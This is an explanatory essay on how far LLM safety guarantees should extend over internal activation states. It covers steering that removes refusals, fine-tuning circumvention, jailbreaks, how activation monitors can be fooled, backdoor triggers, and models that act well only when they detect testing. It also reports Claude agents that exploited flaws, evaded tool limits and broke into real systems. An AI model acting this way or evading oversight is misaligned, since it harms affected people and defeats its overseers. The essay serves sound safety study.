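# Should safety guarantees cover only the internal states a model naturally reaches?

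## Internal states and the scope of a safety claim

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a break-in, and many people would like a guarantee that the refusals will hold. The scope of a guarantee, meaning the range of circumstances it covers, can be stated in terms of what users type or in terms of the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that the program computes between reading a request and producing an answer. Researchers can read and overwrite these numbers while the model runs, and a model that refuses a typed request will often comply once someone alters them. That breaks the guarantee only if the guarantee covers the altered state, and people who work on AI safety disagree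 about whether it should.

A similar question arose earlier about the inputs to machine-learning systems. CleverHans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) distinguishes testing, in which engineers run a system under several conditions and watch for defects, from verification, in which they give convincing reasons to believe that it will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including ones they never tried. It then raises the question of whether to verify only "naturally occurring" legitimate inputs or more than those. A safety guarantee is a verification claim, and the same question applies to the model's internal states.

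### How a prompt becomes a prediction

A prompt is the text that a model receives. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and on a sample of English text each token covers about four characters. The model then looks up a vector for each token, known as the token's embedding. A vector here is just a list of numbers, and its length is a design choice: 4,096 in the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and 16,384 in the one with 405 billion. (Weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay the same while the model runs.)

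The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller of those two models and 126 in the larger. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that starts as the embedding. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The rest is a small neural network that works on each position separately.

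An activation is the value of the running vector at one layer and one position. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the activation at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

A 20-token prompt in the 8-billion-weight Llama produces 20 × 32 = 640 activations of 4,096 numbers each, about 2.6 million numbers in all, so "the state" has to be defined carefully. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the final activation at the last position, because the model computes the next-token prediction from it alone. But someone who edits an activation in a middle layer also has to consider the other positions, since the later layers still use them. The safest definition of the state h is therefore the activations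 at one chosen layer for every position in the prompt. With the weights fixed, h determines the next-token probabilities. It does not fully determine the rest of the answer, which also depends on what the lower layers computed for earlier positions and on whether somebody keeps editing. Much of the literature writes h as a single vector, which does no harm when defining the scope of a claim.

### The claim and the sets it can range over

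A safety claim about internal states has this form:

> For every state h in S, the behaviour that follows from h is acceptable.

S is the scope. "Acceptable" is a deliberately modest standard, which the research post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His idea is that a model would be good enough if it did well on average and never did anything unacceptable. The post describes the risk that a model performs well throughout training but still behaves unacceptably on some input after release.

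The claim covers every state in S, so a single bad state, however rare, makes it false. If the claim holds for S, it also holds for every subset of S. Widening S therefore gives a stronger guarantee that is harder to make true.

There are four obvious candidates for S.

- Ordinary-use states: the activations that arise from the inputs a deployed model normally receives.
- Text-reachable states: the activations that some prompt produces with unmodified weights, however odd the prompt.
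- Small balls around the states of known prompts: every vector within some fixed distance of an activation that a developer has already observed.
- All vectors: every list of numbers of the right length, whether or not anything ever produces it.

The ball idea comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort images or other inputs into categories. Locus Lab (2019) describes training a classifier so that one can certify its answer for a given input and for a whole region of slightly altered versions of that input. Defining the region around activations instead of inputs gives the ball version of S. The balls contain vectors that no prompt produces but omit text-reachable states that lie far from those of every prompt the developer tried, so this version of S does not simply extend the text-reachable set.

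In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) study a question closely related to the all-vectors version: whether a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. Their results for language models let the attacker choose any vectors as embeddings. They note that in typical deployment, the input must instead be a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, so a theorem about freely chosen vectors does not directly apply to text that someone types.

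The phrase "the states a model naturally reaches" causes much confusion because it can mean either the states that arise in ordinary use or all the states that text input can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call an activation natural if at least one prompt produces it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the word more narrowly. It calls behaviour natural to the extent that it resembles the model's output without intervention, and finds that the corresponding activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface fitted to the model's activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that training leaves activations on or near a manifold, and that the rest of the network decodes them less reliably the further an edit pushes them off it.

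The difference matters most for jailbreaks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusals. The attacker needs only query access, meaning they can send the model inputs and see its outputs. A jailbreak prompt is text, so the state it produces is text-reachable, but deployed models don't normally receive such prompts, so the state falls outside ordinary use. A developer who promises safety on "natural" states has therefore promised to withstand jailbreaks if "natural" means text-reachable, but not if it means reached in ordinary use. The boundary of ordinary use can also shift, since a jailbreak that spreads widely enough online becomes something the model receives every day.

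Text-reachable states are finite in number, because a model's vocabulary and maximum prompt length are both finite, but there are far too many to check in practice. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², prompts exactly 20 tokens long, and 20 tokens is only about a sentence. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that strings of this length vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe. A machine that tried a trillion prompts a second for a trillion years would get through only about 3 × 10³¹.

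The text-reachable states are also too numerous to manage, because there are about as many of them as there are prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for a standard transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give different activations at the last position with probability one. Exceptions exist, but only for a vanishingly small set of weights that training will not hit by chance. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a state. The text-reachable states still leave nearly all of the space empty, since a finite set of points cannot fill a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call the gaps "holes".

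### Getting a model into other states

Steering puts a model into a state directly, without going through the text. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, the model computes an activation at each position from the current token and the activations before it, and the person steering then adds a multiple of a chosen vector v:

> steered activation = F(earlier steered activations, current token) + λv

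F is the model's ordinary computation up to the chosen layer, and the number λ sets the strength and sign of the push. The earlier activations on the right-hand side already include the push, so its effects carry forward from token to token. To find v, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. If one set contains harmful requests and the other harmless ones, the result is a refusal direction, and removing that direction makes many models stop refusing. In one test by Mishra and colleagues, a small Llama model refused a request for a program to hack into a secure network, but started to supply one when they subtracted the refusal direction.

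Effective steering can require a change in activation much larger than those that occur naturally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the natural change in activation between a source task and a target task. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model, and they produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, respectively. Vectors of natural size did almost nothing. If this holds more widely, most vectors that work will lie far outside a ball with the radius of one natural change. The result comes from one controlled set-up, and gentler forms of steering may exist, but it suggests that a guarantee over small balls has a very different scope from one over everything steering can do. Text prompts may come even less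 close to covering steered states, since Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly.

An attacker can also change the weights, for example by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning is usually done to suit a model to a particular job, but NIST calls it "fine-tuning circumvention" when the purpose is to remove refusals or other safety measures. Because the weights determine which activation each prompt produces, fine-tuning changes which states text can reach.

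Che and colleagues class both steering and fine-tuning as tampering, meaning changes to a model's activations or weights rather than its input. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and adds that tampering may be accidental. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data to improve its customer service can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. In a defence called latent adversarial training, some developers perturb a model's activations on purpose and train it to behave safely while the perturbation is in place.

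What counts as "every state an adversary can induce" therefore depends on what the adversary can do. Someone who can add any vector to any activation can induce every possible vector. If a perturbation budget limits the size of the addition, they can reach only the states within balls around those that prompts produce. An attacker who can only type is limited to the text-reachable states. A threat model specifies which case applies by stating what the attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. The threat model in *TamperBench* is among the most permissive. Hossain and colleagues assume full access to weights and activations, try many attacks with many settings, and record the worst result. They do require the attack to leave the model's general abilities largely intact, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer do anything useful poses little danger.

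Researchers usually measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting the undesirable behaviour. They argue that many published comparisons of these rates are invalid because studies differ in the harmful requests they start from, the judge that decides success, and the number of tries the attacker gets. The number of tries alone can outweigh the other differences. For example, an attack that works 5% of the time on a single try works at least once in 50 independent tries about 92% of the time. Their analysis covers attacks by prompting, and they note that attacks on weights need a different set-up, so a 90% rate under steering and a 10% rate under prompting may not be comparable.

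A success rate also differs from a guarantee. A rate of 1% refutes a claim about every state in S, provided that the attack stayed inside S, but a rate of zero does not prove the claim, because the search may have missed a state that violates it. Che and colleagues make the same point about testing with prompts, where the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce.

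### An example with one number

In an invented example, a model's internal state is a single number. Three ordinary prompts put the state at 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4. The only other prompt, a rare one that no normal user would type, puts it at 3.1. The model behaves unsafely when the state is between 2.0 and 2.6 or above 3.0, and acceptably otherwise. The developer knows about only the three ordinary prompts.

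| Scope S | States in S | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-use states | 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 | Yes |
| Balls of radius 0.5 around the known prompts' states | Every number from −0.3 to 1.9 | Yes |
| Text-reachable states | 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 3.1 | No, it fails at 3.1 |
| All vectors | Every number | No, it fails between 2.0 and 2.6 and above 3.0 |

Now suppose an attacker steers the model by adding 1.0 to its state. The states 0.2 and 0.9 move to 1.2 and 1.9, where the behaviour is still acceptable. The state 1.4 moves to 2.4, which is unsafe. No prompt produces 2.4, so someone who can only write prompts can't trigger that failure, though they can trigger the one at 3.1 if they find the rare prompt that produces it.

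Fixing either failure also leaves the other in place. If the developer retrains the model so that 3.1 becomes safe and nothing else changes, the claim over all text becomes true, but the steering attack still works. If the developer instead makes the range from 2.0 to 2.6 safe, this steering attack stops working, but the rare prompt is as dangerous as before. Whether the ball claim holds depends entirely on the radius. It fails for any radius above 0.6, because the ball around 1.4 then extends into the unsafe range.

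For a real model, nobody has the list of prompts or a map of the unsafe regions. A tester who steers a model into a failure knows that an unsafe region exists, but usually doesn't know whether any prompt also leads there. Opinions differ on what to make of such a failure. One view is that a guarantee should cover the states a model reaches in use, because only in those states can it harm anyone. A second view is that it should cover every state an adversary can induce. This is in line with an engineering principle that Che and colleagues invoke for testing models, which is that a safety-critical system should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet. A third view is that the guarantee should depend on the attacker's access, so a model that people can only prompt needs a different guarantee from one whose weights anyone can download.

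## The case for covering only states reached in use

The narrowest of these views is based on the purpose of a guarantee, which is to tell people what a model will do once it is in service. An activation that never arises there can't lead to an answer that anyone receives. In the example with one number, making the range from 2.0 to 2.6 safe doesn't help people who can only type, because no prompt leads there. The work also takes time away from fixing failures that users do meet. And a model trained to be careful in states it never enters may also become more careful in the states it does enter, and so refuse users needlessly.

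Engineers have run into this problem when verifying other kinds of neural network. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network that reads camera images and suggests where a car should go next. One way to verify such a network is to search all possible images, with each pixel at any brightness, for one that produces a bad suggestion. They write that this search always finds counterexamples, and that experts reject them because the images (some have no texture at all) are so far from anything a camera on the road would record. Engineers therefore learn nothing about driving from these failures.

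A defender of the narrow scope would put many steering failures in the same class. The steering vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were many times longer than a typical natural change in activation, so a failure they cause in a language model might be comparable to a failure on an image without texture.

The other attraction of a narrow claim is that a developer can check it. The developer can count failures in a sample of real use, or can prove that the model behaves acceptably throughout some region of internal states and monitor whether its states stay there. In both cases "reached in use" means reached in ordinary use, which includes jailbreaks only as often as users send them.

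### Counting failures in a sample

Suppose a developer draws n requests at random from a deployed model's traffic, checks the answers and finds nothing unacceptable. If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

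The 3 in the 3/n bound is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A test of 10,000 samples with no failures bounds the failure rate at about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the checker detects only half of all failures, the bound for a test with no detected failures doubles to 6/n.

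This calculation doesn't use activations. The sample covers whatever internal states come up in real use, in the right proportions, so the developer doesn't need to know where those states are. But the result shows only that bad states come up rarely, which is weaker than showing that every state in S leads to acceptable behaviour. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.03% still allows 300 unacceptable answers. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but it is plainly not if they are working instructions for a weapon. A bound of one in a billion would take three billion clean samples, and a person or an automated system would have to check them all.

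Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a way to estimate such small probabilities with less sampling. They point out that sampling that finds no failures can't distinguish a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They worked with three very small transformers, of one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish tokens. A "failure" meant that the model ranked a particular token first. To learn the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion samples for each model and kind of input, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

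The methods that did best use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then weight each hit to correct for the change. For example, if an input has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in real use and a one-in-ten chance in the altered distribution, a hit on it counts as 1/100,000 of a hit. These methods work only if the search finds some inputs that cause the failure, so they are limited by how hard it is to find jailbreaks.

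Wu and Hilton's other approach avoids that search by working with activations. It records the activation just before the unembedding step for each sampled prompt, then splits it into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder uncorrelated with that part. It then combines every first part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, so 65,536 recorded activations yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

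The activation method beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because in some cases no search for an input could succeed. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

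The method's weak point is its assumption of independence, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) attribute the method's tendency to overestimate rare events to this assumption, which ignores the outliers and heavy tails in real activations. Their replacement breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. For example, nine successive steps that each succeed one time in ten have a combined probability of one in a billion. At each step, the program discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies around while keeping them close to typical activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on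 the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer the older method for that reason.

Both activation methods estimate how often use will reach a bad state, but they do so with vectors that no sampled prompt produced, and so go outside the states reached in use. This is a little awkward for the narrow view. It is legitimate, because the final number is still a probability over real inputs, but the number's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution describes typical activations. The evidence also comes from tiny models and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could filter it out, and that the behaviour people really worry about involves long answers or chains of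 actions.

### A proof that holds until an alarm goes off

Cheng and colleagues were able to make a claim about every state in a region by making the claim conditional. The car network they studied, which Audi developed as a standby system, computes the next point on the route and the car's orientation there. They used a five-step procedure to prove properties such as that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

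1. Choose a layer close to the output, so that only a small part of the network remains to be analysed.
2. Run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each number in that layer. If one of them ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, its interval is [−0.1, 0.6]. All the intervals together form a box that encloses every recorded activation.
3. Train a small extra network that reads the same layer and reports whether the road in the image bends to the right.
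4. Use a solver to search the whole box for a vector that the extra network labels "bends right" and that the remaining layers turn into "steer far left". If the solver shows that there is none, the property holds for every state in the box.
5. While the car is driving, check whether each new activation lies in the box, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

The result is a guarantee that the behaviour is acceptable if the state is in this region, together with an alarm that goes off when the state is outside it. This answers the objection about absurd images, because the proof no longer has to cover them. If one does turn up, it may well set off the alarm.

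But a plain box is often too big. Suppose two numbers in the layer always rise and fall together, so that the recorded pairs run from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The box also contains (0, 1), which no image produces, and the solver may find a failure there. Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring numbers, which excludes such corners. The region still contains some vectors that no image produces, so a proof that covers it establishes more than the narrow claim needs.

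Using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead in that case, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. An extra network trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the layers near the output had already discarded that information. If the extra network that detects right-hand bends misses some of them, the proof doesn't cover those images, and the guarantee becomes statistical.

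*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), an earlier paper on the same idea, makes clear that an alarm is more informative than the absence of one. The recorded region includes every pattern seen in training and some others, so an alarm always means the pattern is new, but a new pattern inside the region raises no alarm. If the proof in step 4 has succeeded, this doesn't matter, because behaviour is acceptable anywhere in the region. Without the proof, the absence of an alarm shows only that the pattern is inside the region.

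Monitoring has carried over to language models, but the proof, as far as anyone has shown publicly, has not, at least for models of the size that companies deploy. The car network was easier to verify because its last layers were simple enough for exact solvers, it gave one short numerical output per image, and a few linear inequalities described a bad output. A language model runs again for every token of its answer, and each run depends on the tokens before it. Nobody knows how to write "helps with a break-in" as inequalities over token probabilities. The box would also be enormous. In a layer with 4,096 numbers per position, it would include the vector in which every number takes its largest recorded value at once. A proof would have to cover that vector too, which is the kind of requirement the narrow view was meant to avoid.

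Developers do use alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This classifier looks for particular kinds of bad behaviour, whereas the alarm in the car would go off at anything unfamiliar. There is also no proof that the actions the classifier lets through are safe.

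Monitors that read activations can also be fooled, since a model may behave badly while its activations look normal. A defender of the narrow scope can reply that fooling a monitor deliberately usually takes an adversary, and the safety claim excludes adversaries. A separate check on the model's actions can also catch some of what the monitor misses.

### Keeping states within the normal range

Besides raising an alarm about an unusual state, a developer can push it back toward normal. The best-documented example is activation capping, described in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot is a model trained to play one character, a helpful assistant, but it can play many others. The researchers had models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over the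 roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A state's position along this axis indicates how closely the model's behavior matches that of the default assistant.

Capping sets a floor τ on that position:

> h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation at one position in one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along it. If v has length 1 and the floor is 5, the formula moves an activation at 3 up to 5 by adding 2v, and leaves an activation at 7 unchanged. The name is slightly confusing because the "cap" is a minimum.

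Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded answers, which is also about where the average assistant response lies. Capping one layer did little, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Against 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to take on a harmful persona, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised a few scores slightly.

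This is a good result for a method that leaves the weights alone and barely reduces usefulness, but it is not a guarantee. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time on the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, and a 60% cut from the lower figure leaves about 26%. A state can also be normal along one direction and abnormal along any of the thousands of others. Capping is itself a form of steering. If the proof by Mishra and colleagues extends to it, almost surely no prompt produces the edited activations, so capping would keep the model near its normal range on one measure by putting it in states that ordinary use would never produce.

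The normal range also depends on whose use the developer measured. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines the same layers of the same Qwen model and finds that thresholds calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages. Where a language's default state lies below the English floor, the cap would push the state up even during ordinary answers. More generally, under the narrow scope, a region fitted to one group of users can misclassify another group's everyday requests.

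*AlphaSteer* (2025) edits activations more selectively. Instead of adding a fixed steering vector to an activation h, it adds Δh, where Δ is a matrix that the developer trains. Training restricts Δ to act on directions in which activations from harmless prompts have almost no component, so for those prompts Δh is close to zero and the state hardly changes. For malicious prompts, Δh is close to a vector that makes the model refuse. In the experiments, the method induced refusals more reliably than earlier steering methods across a wide range of jailbreaks, and activations from harmless prompts mostly stayed the same even as the steering grew stronger.

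AlphaSteer builds the narrow view into its arithmetic by leaving familiar states alone and intervening elsewhere. The corresponding weakness is that a harmless request of a kind missing from the training prompts may have a component in one of the "empty" directions, and the method could then push it towards refusal. AlphaSteer's performance also seems to vary by model. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) presents a rival method that decides token by token how strongly to steer. This method balanced safety and usefulness better than AlphaSteer on all three models tested, and AlphaSteer did particularly badly on Qwen 2.5 7B.

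### When ordinary use changes

All of these methods learn what is normal from a sample and rely on later use resembling it. Wu and Hilton give several reasons to doubt that it will. A deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, so events too rare to appear in training can still happen. The mix of inputs can also change, through jailbreaks or because a model turns out to have learned the wrong goal and pursues it in new circumstances. The hardest case is a model that checks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. A sampling bound from tests gives no assurance about such a model in deployment, however many clean samples there are. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* similarly argues that driving test data will very probably differ from what cars meet on the road, which makes any probabilistic claim hard to certify.

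A conversation can move a model out of its normal range even if the mix of users stays the same. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 conversations on each subject. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character during coding and writing but drifted away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, though nobody was attempting a jailbreak. In one case Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. In a separate experiment, how far a model had moved from the assistant end of the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it then answered a harmful question. People do bring emotional problems to chatbots, so these states occur in ordinary use, and a developer who sampled mainly coding requests would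 have missed them.

The incidents of 2026 involved agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. The models reached these states while working on tasks Anthropic had set, without an outside attacker steering them or writing a jailbreak.

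More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which the company had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as bad.

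Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is an average of one in 120 million. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so the transcripts are far from independent samples, and the average is a poor guide to what happens when that particular misconfiguration is present. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The two figures involve different models and different standards of severity, and the cybersecurity safeguards of the released models were off in both sets of tests, so neither is a failure rate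 for a public product. Still, they show how much the measured rate can depend on which situations are sampled.

These cases give some support to the narrow scope. The harm came from states that models reached in the course of their work, which are the states this view would have developers examine, and no amount of hardening against extreme steering vectors would obviously have prevented it. Developers could also calculate a separate bound for each kind of situation, including agents with internet access, so that an average doesn't hide the risk in a rare but dangerous setting. But this only helps with situations somebody has thought of, and nobody knew about the misconfiguration. A guarantee limited to ordinary use needs an accurate description of that use, which the people running the models didn't have in these cases.

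### What a real claim about deployed models rests on

Companies don't yet publish safety claims in either of the forms above. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that they don't make structured, standardised claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

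Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the more detailed attempts to assess the risks of AI models. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers don't want, sets out eight main claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from misalignment confined to certain contexts is low. The evidence against severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic designed training to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. None of the eight claims specifies a set of activations, and they rate harm as "low" or "unlikely" without proving that it can't happen.

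The stated limitations resemble the problems with sampling. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case the test results don't represent ordinary use. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which is again the problem of rare bad states. Relevant abilities might also change suddenly as models grow.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the process.

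The reviewers agreed to do the work before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they had less access to information than that update describes. They expect future reviews to have different terms. Someone with only the report can check the company's reasoning, but has to trust most of the test results behind it.

The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. This is an awkward basis for a guarantee about ordinary use, because the next generation of models may have different covert abilities. To the extent that the states reached in use do little harm only because the models lack such abilities, Anthropic has to argue the claim again for each more capable model.

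## The case for covering every state an adversary can induce

A model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger can look safe in a sample of ordinary use, because the trigger may not appear in the sample. The argument for guarantees with a wider scope started from models like this. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit posts by Paul Christiano (2019), Evan Hubinger (2019) and Adam Jermyn (2022) with shaping their paper, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. The posts share the idea of giving whoever searches for failures more power than a person who can only type prompts.

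### Triggers that no tester can produce

Hubinger's post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, begins with adversarial training, in which an adversary (a person or another program) searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. This only works if the adversary can find the input. Christiano's example of an input it won't find involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes from a public factoring challenge. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but nobody knew the factors when Hubinger wrote.

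Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. A tester who has fully worked out this rule from the weights still can't write a prompt that triggers the bad behavior. But such a prompt is a little over 600 digits long, and anyone who knew the factors could type it, so the dangerous state is text-reachable. A claim that the model is safe on all text is therefore false, though no tester can show this by prompting. If somebody publishes the factors, they will start to appear in the model's inputs.

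The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Hubinger also gave the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A tester in 2019 couldn't even be sure that an input containing such a proof existed.

Models that fail at random, without any trigger, are easier to deal with, but the numbers are still discouraging. Hubinger supposes that a model has behaved acceptably in n independent tests and will then be used m times. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the chance of at least one failure in use is:

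> m / (m + n + 1)

If a model passes a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is about 50%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 100 tests for every use, which is infeasible for any popular product. The estimate also assumes that the tests are indistinguishable from real use, which is false for a model that fails only when it encounters a trigger.

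### Describing the situation instead of finding the input

Christiano avoids this problem by letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing one, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Someone who understands how the model works may be able to tell what it would do on such an input without knowing the factors.

Christiano sets two requirements for these descriptions. If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, the adversary should be able to find such a description easily. It must also remain easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them. The second requirement rules out a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass because it already assumes the failure.

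Hubinger thought it might be unnatural to ban particular descriptions, and proposed weighting them instead. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

> P(failure in use) ≈ the largest value, over all descriptions α, of P(α) × P(failure | α)

P(α) is the chance that an input in real use fits the description α, and P(failure | α) is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. If one request in ten million fits the description and the model misbehaves on 90% of those requests, the product is 9 × 10⁻⁸. If no request ever fits, the product is zero, however badly the model would behave. The training penalty is this product for the description the adversary picks.

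The product can't be larger than the true failure rate, because it counts only failures on inputs that fit α, but it can be much smaller. If a model has ten separate triggers, each causing one failure in a hundred million requests, it fails once in ten million requests overall, and a description of one trigger covers only a tenth of those failures. The adversary could make the product equal the failure rate by choosing "an input on which this model fails" as its description, but then estimating P(α) would mean estimating the failure rate itself. Hubinger allows such descriptions and accepts that they only move the work from the adversary to whoever estimates the probabilities.

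In the post, a strengthened version of the model makes the estimate, with people involved at least at the start. This requires knowing which situations will arise in use and understanding the model well enough to predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody can generate. An uncertain estimate is enough to reject a bad model, but approving a good one requires confidence. Hubinger therefore considers the most critical condition to be that some capable model is also transparent enough to verify. He writes that the approach has little chance of working without tools for that kind of transparency.

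The left side of the formula is the rate of failure in use, which defenders of the narrow scope also want to know. Hubinger uses imagined situations to estimate that rate and gives no weight to situations that will never arise. The argument supports looking for failures across a wide range of situations, but it doesn't show that a guarantee has to hold in all of them.

### Imposing the state

Latent adversarial training lets the adversary change the model's activations directly instead of describing an input. A model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048 has to check for them somewhere, and some of its activations must differ depending on the result. An adversary that finds this difference can set those activations to their "match" values while the model processes an ordinary prompt, and see what the model does without knowing the factors.

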